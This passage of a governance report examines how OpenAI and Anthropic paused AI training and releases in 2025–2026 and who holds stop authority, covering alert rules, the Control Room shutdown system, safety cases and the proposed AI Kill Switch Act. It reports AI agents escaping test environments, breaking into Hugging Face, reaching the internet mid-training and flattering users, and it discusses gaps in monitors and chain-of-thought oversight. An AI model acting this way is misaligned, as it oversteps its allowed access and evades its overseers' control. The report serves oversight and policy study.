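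OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Difficult routes, or routes that the monitors would notice, could still exist. METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had already been running for 22 days when OpenAI announced the resumption on October 23.

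### A model that stayed on the shelf

On September 28, while training was still paused, news broke that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns that the company's researchers raised, and says that OpenAI needed to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI has not announced a date or a condition for releasing the model.

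Of the eight cases, this is the closest to a plain no-op decision, because the earlier version of Astra remained in service. It also looks like the reverse of the GPT-4o case, in which OpenAI released the update despite staff misgivings. But the testers in 2025 reported only an impression, and the scores were favourable, whereas the concern in 2026 was unauthorised behaviour, and the company had spent that summer dealing with the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI may have become more willing to listen to its staff, or it may have had more reason to take this warning seriously.

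### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts this with OpenAI's pause in September, which followed an escape.

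Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems to better protect its models from theft. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems.

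After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The improvement loop does not stop during this wait, because older models can continue the research. Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). He described the 14-day wait as experimental and said that Anthropic might lengthen it.

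### The eight stops side by side

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery, noticed after release | The update | ChatGPT, on the earlier version | Permanent for that update; the rollback took about a day | None, since the update did not return |
| OpenAI, long-running model, by mid-2026 | Unauthorised acts during staff use | Internal access | Retraining and testing of the model | Dates undisclosed; over some weeks before July 20 | Better results on recreated failures |
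| OpenAI, after Hugging Face, July and August 2026 | Intrusion during testing | Tool-using runs in research clusters; RL on models meant for deployment; the largest RL run | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks for the RL pause; until August 28 for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring; more evidence of good behaviour |
| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Signs of Critical cyberattack ability | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Varied by workload | Meeting the standard |
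| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Three intrusions during testing | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk training | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Company's judgement, environment by environment |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agent reached the internet on September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Presumably customers' use | 11 days from the incident | Gap closed and further red-teaming done |
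| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers' safety concerns | Public release | The earlier Astra | Open-ended | None announced |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new advanced models | Existing products; safety work | At least six weeks for pretraining | Satisfactory progress on safety by January |

Five of the eight stops followed misbehaviour in use, testing or training. Two followed warnings about a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and the last had no specific trigger. In every case the developer either decided for itself when it had done enough to resume or has kept the right to decide.

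The record contains one real test of that judgement. In August, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research environments, and on August 28 it judged them safe enough for its largest run. An agent reached the internet 23 days later. It is not public whether this happened in the same run, but the August repairs were supposed to prevent such access throughout the company's higher-risk work. Reviewers with no stake in the schedule might also have missed the gap, but they would have had less reason to hurry.

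### Restraint, or something less

The more hopeful reading is that these companies can stop, and have done so while competing hard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the August pause that the company would act unilaterally until the industry agreed on shared standards. OpenAI says that the new security work caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. In February Anthropic dropped its formal commitment to pause, but it still delayed a model in November. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial concession, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would give up half of it by delaying six weeks.

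Sceptics reply that the companies stopped very little. Axios wrote of both companies in August, "But neither is stopping", and a commenter in the online discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* pointed out that the pause covered only some of the training, for two weeks. Anthropic's delay looks small compared with its pace of improvement. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all of that progress stopped for six weeks, the rate over a full year would still be about 1.8 times the old one (2 × 46/52). The real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic is delaying only pretraining.

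A narrow pause can still be right. If only tool-using runs can reach other organisations' computers, halting those runs removes most of the immediate danger, and training a small model in a sealed environment helps the company find out what went wrong. The objection is stronger against the claim that such pauses slow AI development as a whole. Two weeks without one kind of training probably changed little beyond the dates of a few results.

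Some critics go further and suspect that the pauses were convenient. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, at $83 each, and the price fell below that in the following week. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was also facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Anthropic sacrificed little by a delay that pleased both investors and critics.

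The share price is weak evidence of a motive, though. Anthropic could not have known how investors would react, and a single day's rise in a newly listed, volatile stock may have had other causes. A better reason for doubt is that outsiders don't know the schedules, so they couldn't tell if a developer that needed six more weeks to prepare its computers described the wait as a safety measure. The abandoned training run and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra are harder to explain this way, because each time OpenAI gave up something it had already paid for.

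None of these stops tested what a company would do if its conditions remained unmet for months while a rival moved ahead. OpenAI's longest dated training pause ended within weeks, and the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge, Condon reports. The wording of the conditions is therefore important. OpenAI's September pause was to last until the company had completed specific checks, so training would have stayed off if nobody had made a decision. Anthropic's delay ends on a set date unless somebody judges the progress inadequate and extends it. After the 14-day wait, a new model can start work on its successor even if the people testing it have not finished, unless someone steps in.

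## Who may stop training or release under the developers' own rules

When an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet in September 2026, the company already had a written rule about who should stop such a run and how quickly. It has since drafted rules for approving a run before it starts, and it has older rules for releasing a finished model. The people with authority to stop the process differ at each stage, as do the consequences of a missed decision.

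### Thirty minutes to rule out an alert

OpenAI announced its rule for single runs in August, after the Hugging Face intrusion. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. To find violations, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to other AI models, which examine the agent's tool use, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

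The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the run to continue. Under the opposite rule, the run would continue until somebody proved that the alert was real. The two rules differ only when the evidence isn't clear within half an hour, which is likely if an agent has done something new at 3 a.m. and the engineer on call has thousands of lines of its activity to read. The wording implies that the three teams should also pause if they disagree, because a disagreement is not a conclusive finding.

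Suppose that after half an hour the teams still see a 5% chance of a real violation. Pausing is better if letting a real violation continue would do more than 19 times as much harm as a needless pause (0.95/0.05). At a 1% chance, it would have to do more than 99 times as much. A 1% chance is still inconclusive, so the rule makes sense only if a violation can do far more harm than a pause. That seems a reasonable assumption for an agent with internet access, because developers can usually resume training from a saved copy but can't undo a break-in at another company.

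The rule applies to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On August 7 OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds about 20% overhead, but this varies a good deal between jobs and excludes on-call staff time and delays from false alarms.

The 30 minutes also start late, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after suspicious activity surfaces in the monitoring system. An agent may therefore have an hour to act even if everybody follows the rule. The new system would have been fast enough in July, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the Hugging Face intrusion, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test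 environment. They broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours later. But the replay was an easy test, because OpenAI built the system after that intrusion and knew what it had to catch.

The time limit starts only if a monitor notices the violation. The monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and Fortune cites research showing that this is not always an accurate account of the model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

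In September, the monitoring system flagged the agent's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If the August rule's half hour began with that review, the run should have stopped no later than about 48 minutes after the breach. Staff stopped it after roughly 2 hours and 48 minutes. Business Today notes that the early alert let the team investigate while the run was still underway, but under the August rule most of that investigation should have taken place with the run paused. The staff had the authority to stop the run but spent the time on diagnosis, much as Knight Capital's technicians had.

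### What an automatic pause would add

A pause that takes effect unless somebody cancels it would still have worked in September. That month, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's end goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, but that people were making the decision for now. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a mechanism that could carry out such shutdowns.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops research jobs. Each job has an identification number, which it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, whenever it needs model output. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, the engine refuses every further request. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests.

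OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because the engine has fewer and more uniform parts than its research code, which changes often and comes from many teams. This is close to the small, separate shutdown module that Carey recommends. However, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's own process may continue after it loses access to the model. A program that an agent has already started might therefore finish its work.

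The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitoring model can now order a stop, as people can. If OpenAI's Control Room system breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines block all requests until it returns. In November this already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

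CIOL points out that the 35 seconds start only after someone or something has decided to stop. Those seconds would have been about 1% of the 48 minutes that the August rule allowed in September, so OpenAI would gain little from its plan to cut them to zero. It would be more useful to know how long the decision takes. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts, and it has not disclosed any independent test of the system.

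### Approval before a run starts

On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for approving frontier RL training with safety cases. In other safety-critical industries, developers use safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI applies them earlier, to RL training, and its guidelines don't cover later use of the model inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

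IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* gives the fullest account of who decides. Several senior managers review the safety case, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and the research lead or a research vice-president, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the training are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews.

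Under this arrangement, a run cannot start without every required approval, and a single objection blocks it. The weak point is the research lead, who is both a reviewer and one of the managers responsible for the run. The performance review gives them a reason to reject a poor safety case. But they presumably also have to deliver the model, and missing a deadline is more noticeable than avoiding an accident.

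OpenAI also wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This would help when nobody answers the page, but it would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer acknowledged that alert within minutes. It would be better to use the trigger in the August rule and pause the run after 30 minutes unless a reviewer has recorded why the alert is false. The Indian Express describes the proposal as an alert that both pages someone and pauses the run, which would be stricter if OpenAI builds it that way.

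Another OpenAI guideline extends rollback to a model's effects on other models. Developers use models to generate training data for other models and to grade their answers. If a model turns out to be misaligned after a month of grading, withdrawing it does not remove its influence on the models it graded. OpenAI therefore wants to be able to trace all such uses of a model and remove their effects where necessary. It also recommends keeping records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, such as write-once storage, so that investigators can trust them.

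OpenAI already does some of this, but the rest is still an aim. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. IT之家 reports that the company had begun to put the recommendations into effect and expected them to change. Raj reports that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case before it could run. This requirement depends on the safety cases being accurate, and the one for the September run wrongly assumed that the agent couldn't reach the internet.

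The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but wants more vetoes, including for the board and members of the technical staff, so that people at one level of management don't hold all of them. Engineers' vetoes would add more than another executive's, because engineers see different evidence from their managers. thezvi would also count a model's attempt to break its limits as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Otherwise, a developer could treat a run with many failed escapes as free of incidents.

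### Who decides for the company

OpenAI's main rules for releasing models, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), distinguish two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. At the Critical level, a lack of safeguards can therefore stop training as well as release.

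Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group has no authority to order a stop. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the group's leaders serve rotating one-year terms.

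The board committee has more power, at least over releases. It can postpone one until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. In 2025, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This makes the committee the strongest check in OpenAI's published structure. But if the committee doesn't act, leadership's approval of a release presumably stands.

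OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" also review the company's decisions, and the board committee may oversee them, but the wording doesn't guarantee that either body will see every case.

The company also decides which level a model has reached. After the July intrusion, several safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models appeared to have already crossed the Critical threshold (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On the experts' reading, OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development, but their opinion had no formal effect.

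OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This practice makes this discretion less worrying because, as with the 30-minute rule, doubt leads to caution. The framework also requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A company could use these conditions as triggers for withdrawing the model. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it enough.

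Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to this framework, and OpenAI's legal department manages the process. Important changes go to the board committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee its risks under EU rules. The arrangement resembles an improvement loop that can rewrite its own acceptance gate. OpenAI promises to publish these changes and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders may learn of a change up to a month after it is made.

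### What Anthropic has kept

In the first generation of these policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards proved insufficient. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also found that all three companies planned to explore oversight by outsiders or their boards. Anthropic dropped its formal commitment to pause in February 2026.

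Its chief executive has since made a broader and vaguer promise. WPXI reports that Amodei considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That condition is much harder to meet than a missing safeguard, because a company can believe that safe AI is possible in general while its next model lacks adequate protection.

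The November delay was a decision for one model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check it, because outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see when training begins. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The stronger complaint is that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed.

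The same is true of the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build more capable ones. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. The distinction can be hard to make, because an experiment that makes a model follow long instructions more reliably could count as safety work but would also make the model a better researcher.

The table compares these arrangements, along with what happens if nobody makes a decision.

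| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who can restart | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a run with a top-priority alert | Monitoring system | Safety, security and research teams | Not specified | Not specified | The run continues until staff or the monitor stop it |
| OpenAI: a new frontier RL run, under the September guidelines | Managers responsible for the safety case | Senior reviewers | Any one reviewer, by veto | Whoever obtains approval of the safety case | The run does not start |
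| OpenAI: a release | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board committee, which can delay it | Leadership, once the model meets the committee's criteria | The model stays unreleased |
| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | Anthropic | Anthropic | No outside body | Anthropic, once it is satisfied with its progress on safety | Not specified; January is the earliest start |

The August rule requires three teams to pause but does not name anyone who must agree before the run continues. The research team could argue for a restart as soon as the alert looks less serious, and the safety team would have no stated right to refuse. Requiring a new or amended safety case after every such pause would extend the reviewers' vetoes to the restart.

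### Outsiders who can look but not stop

In November OpenAI let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, begin assessing its safety work from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that they will focus first on models during training and internal use, to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo, for example, is sending six people for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether monitors would detect models that did so.

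Altman had promised in September that such assessors would have "employee-like access". Researchers interviewed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the actual access much narrower. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

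Under Apollo's terms, it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These restrictions matter most for vague warnings like the one testers gave before the GPT-4o release, which an assessor is more likely to hear in conversation than to find in a test report.

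The assessors' announced job is to investigate and publish their findings. They can embarrass a company that starts a training run with a weak safety case, which may persuade it to stop, but someone at OpenAI still has to give the order.

### The cost of stopping alone

Even a developer with a perfect procedure for stopping may not want to use it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises a rigorous check first, according to AiNews. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

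Suppose two developers are about to train models that neither can monitor well. If both wait for better monitoring, each gains 3. If both go ahead, each gains 1, because accidents become more likely. If only one goes ahead, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. Each developer does better by going ahead whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Yet both would be better off if both waited.

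A shared rule can change the choice if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 1. The penalty must be larger when violations are hard to detect. If outsiders notice only a quarter of them, it must exceed 4. The example leaves out a developer's concern for people outside the two companies, which could make waiting attractive even without a rule. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped work without waiting for each other.

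On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such a rule in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. It would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers could raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. The post cites OpenAI's September pause as an example of the problem, because the company accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

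The proposal would apply the logic of the 30-minute rule to the whole industry, so a developer that can't show that continuing is safe would have to wait. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay Pachocki published on November 22.

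### How to measure a threshold

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those two tokens, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is suitable as a shared standard in some ways, because developers can calculate this single number for any model that assigns probabilities to text, without judging whether an answer is good.

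InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes the values are difficult to compare between laboratories. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. If one model has a perplexity of 16 on a text of 100 tokens, and another assigns the text the same total probability but divides it into 200 tokens, the second model's perplexity is 4, even though both predict the text equally well. A shared standard would need to use the same text for every model and measure prediction per character or in another common unit.

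He also concedes that perplexity does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers teach much of that reasoning with RL, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August and September. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore fail to register progress at the stage where OpenAI has had the most trouble with its agents. The other evaluations would have to measure that progress, and OpenAI has not yet specified them.

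OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time as a first step, although it regards the data as commercially sensitive. But the values come from the company's internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. In the two-developer example, this inability to verify raises the required penalty from just over 1 to several times that. Embedded assessors could calculate the values independently if developers gave them the necessary access.

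The post also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Without an enforcer, each developer would judge for itself whether it had demonstrated enough, as it does now. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint safety-standards body by early 2027. That body might enforce the limits, but its members would be competitors judging one another, each with an interest in strict rules for its rivals and loose ones for itself.

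Amodei hopes that competition can also raise standards. Anthropic tells recruits who chose it for a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. A developer could set this kind of example from second place. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that competition can raise standards this way but doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm if Anthropic's own standards are too low, because the company also encourages others to race towards more capable AI.

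A pledge is also easy to make when it depends on everyone else. In June, Tech Trenches objected to an earlier Anthropic promise to slow down if every rival did, arguing that at least one never would. OpenAI's proposal could fail in the same way if the largest developers sign up but one capable competitor stays out. It would help if each developer stated in advance what it would do then, including how long it would wait and which of its own requirements it would never relax.

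## Laws and bills on shutdown authority

AI developers' own rules let them decide whether to stop. In automated trading and medical devices, the law already specifies who must be able to stop a system. For the most advanced AI models, legislators have so far produced mainly proposals.

### Stops that the law already requires

US brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that the SEC adopted in 2010. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, their size or their duplication of earlier orders. This requirement is closer to an automatic no-op decision than to a kill switch, which the rule does not mention, because the system blocks an order above the limit before it reaches the market, even if nobody is watching. Knight Capital had a limit on the account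 where its unwanted shares piled up, but that limit was not connected to the router.

European rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, require a kill function. A trading firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. Its compliance staff must either have access to the function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. This avoids a situation in which someone has the authority to stop a system but lacks the password.

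The firm's monitoring must also raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. During its failure, Knight made an average of about 7,400 trades every five seconds, and a kill function can't reverse completed trades. Trading venues must have a kill function too, which they can use when a member asks or when erroneous duplicate orders fill the order book. The venue can therefore stop a firm's trading even when the firm's own systems have failed.

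US law regulates the improvement loop for medical software. Since late 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. It can then make those changes without seeking approval again. A significant change outside the plan needs a new FDA review, so the current version stays in use while the agency decides.

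The law also limits one route to bio-creep, the slow decline that Feng and colleagues studied. A competitor seeking approval by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed under a plan. A device can still decline slowly under its own manufacturer's plan, depending on what the plan requires each update to be compared with.

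If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm, it must order the responsible company to stop distributing the device immediately, even if no one has been hurt. The company can have a hearing within ten days.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing, but a customer-support agent that answers questions and pays refunds would not normally count as high-risk.

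These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14 will guarantee only that a person can stop the system, which will keep running unless that person acts.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate provisions, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market,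 so these powers are poorly suited to stopping an improvement loop that is still training a new model.

### An export order that worked as a kill switch

The US government has already used a law written for another purpose to force a developer to switch off advanced models. In mid-2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Mondaq's *Kill Switches in Artificial Intelligence* explains that Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it had to disable access for everyone. British customers lost the models without warning.

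The order's effect was broader than its terms because Anthropic had no way to cut off only the users it covered. A power to stop an AI system is therefore only as precise as the technical means of carrying out the order. Even a developer that can block individual accounts would have needed to know each user's nationality to block only the users covered.

Export law is also an odd basis for stopping a dangerous system. It governs who receives a technology, so it doesn't address a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. The sponsors of the main bill in Congress cite the episode as a reason for a dedicated law, complaining that the Department of Commerce had to use export law "awkwardly" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

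### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would impose duties on a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

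Few companies would qualify. Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the revenue threshold should reassure businesses that only use AI. The company with the support agent would have no duties, but its agent would stop working if the government shut down the model it runs on. Some businesses are already adding similar shutdown terms to their contracts with AI vendors.

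A covered developer would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model's inference, meaning its production of outputs
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security would create these duties by rule within 90 days of the Act becoming law. Until the department writes the rule, a developer would have no duty to maintain the switch. The bill doesn't provide for a missed deadline.

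The sponsors also promise a graduated response, which could include slowing the model down, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. In improvement loops, that last step is called a rollback. But the bill only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring such a framework. A developer with no options between full service and full shutdown might therefore comply, provided it could also suspend individual accounts.

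The bill does not require developers to test their switches. This is a serious gap, because Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 came from using a familiar switch on a kind of rule it had never been used on. The bill also doesn't count a failure to comply as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could let a developer whose switch failed in an emergency escape a penalty by repairing it three weeks later.

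### Who gives the order and how a company can contest it

The Secretary could order a developer to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The decision would go through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. They would have no veto, so stop authority would rest with one department. The bill recognises four kinds of incident:

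- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

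Only the second kind requires any harm, so the government could act on a near miss, such as a model that changes its own safety restrictions without permission. The fourth kind is so broad that it could arguably include the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, if one describes winning their approval as the model's goal.

The developer, not the government, would carry out the order. Officials would get no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The developer would also save the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance through audits, operational data or inspections.

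Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that earns $50 billion a year from AI, $20 million is about 15% of a day's revenue. A shutdown might cost more than that, so the fine alone might not persuade the company to comply. The government could also go to court to enforce the order, and open defiance would have consequences well beyond the fine.

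A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and does not prevent the court from suspending the order before ruling.

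The model would therefore keep running if the Secretary never decided whether an incident had occurred, but would stay stopped if the Secretary ordered a stop and then did nothing more. Keeping it stopped fits the earlier argument that a halted loop should stay halted until someone has examined it. But the bill sets no criterion for resuming and no expiry date for orders. A developer that took two weeks to repair the fault would miss the deadline for reconsideration and have to rely on the court or the Secretary's goodwill.

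### Whether it would have covered the July intrusion

The sponsors say their bill addresses the problems behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have qualified as a covered company, but the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's computers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the evaluation it had given them, and that this was another kind of structured testing, which the bill does not define. Limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would settle the question and still let developers provoke bad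 behaviour safely.

Even with that change, a federal order would probably have come too late. The agents reached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after their escape, and a developer would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The department could act sooner if it learned of the escape some other way. In most fast-moving incidents, though, the developer would have to stop the system first, and a federal order would mainly serve to prevent a repeat or to overrule a developer that wanted to continue.

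The agent that reached the internet during OpenAI's training run in September is a clearer case, because the run was not a test and an agent that gets around its restrictions fits the description of a loss-of-control scenario fairly well. Staff ended the run by hand within three hours, so the report to the government would have arrived long afterward.

### Whether it would reach a loop inside a company

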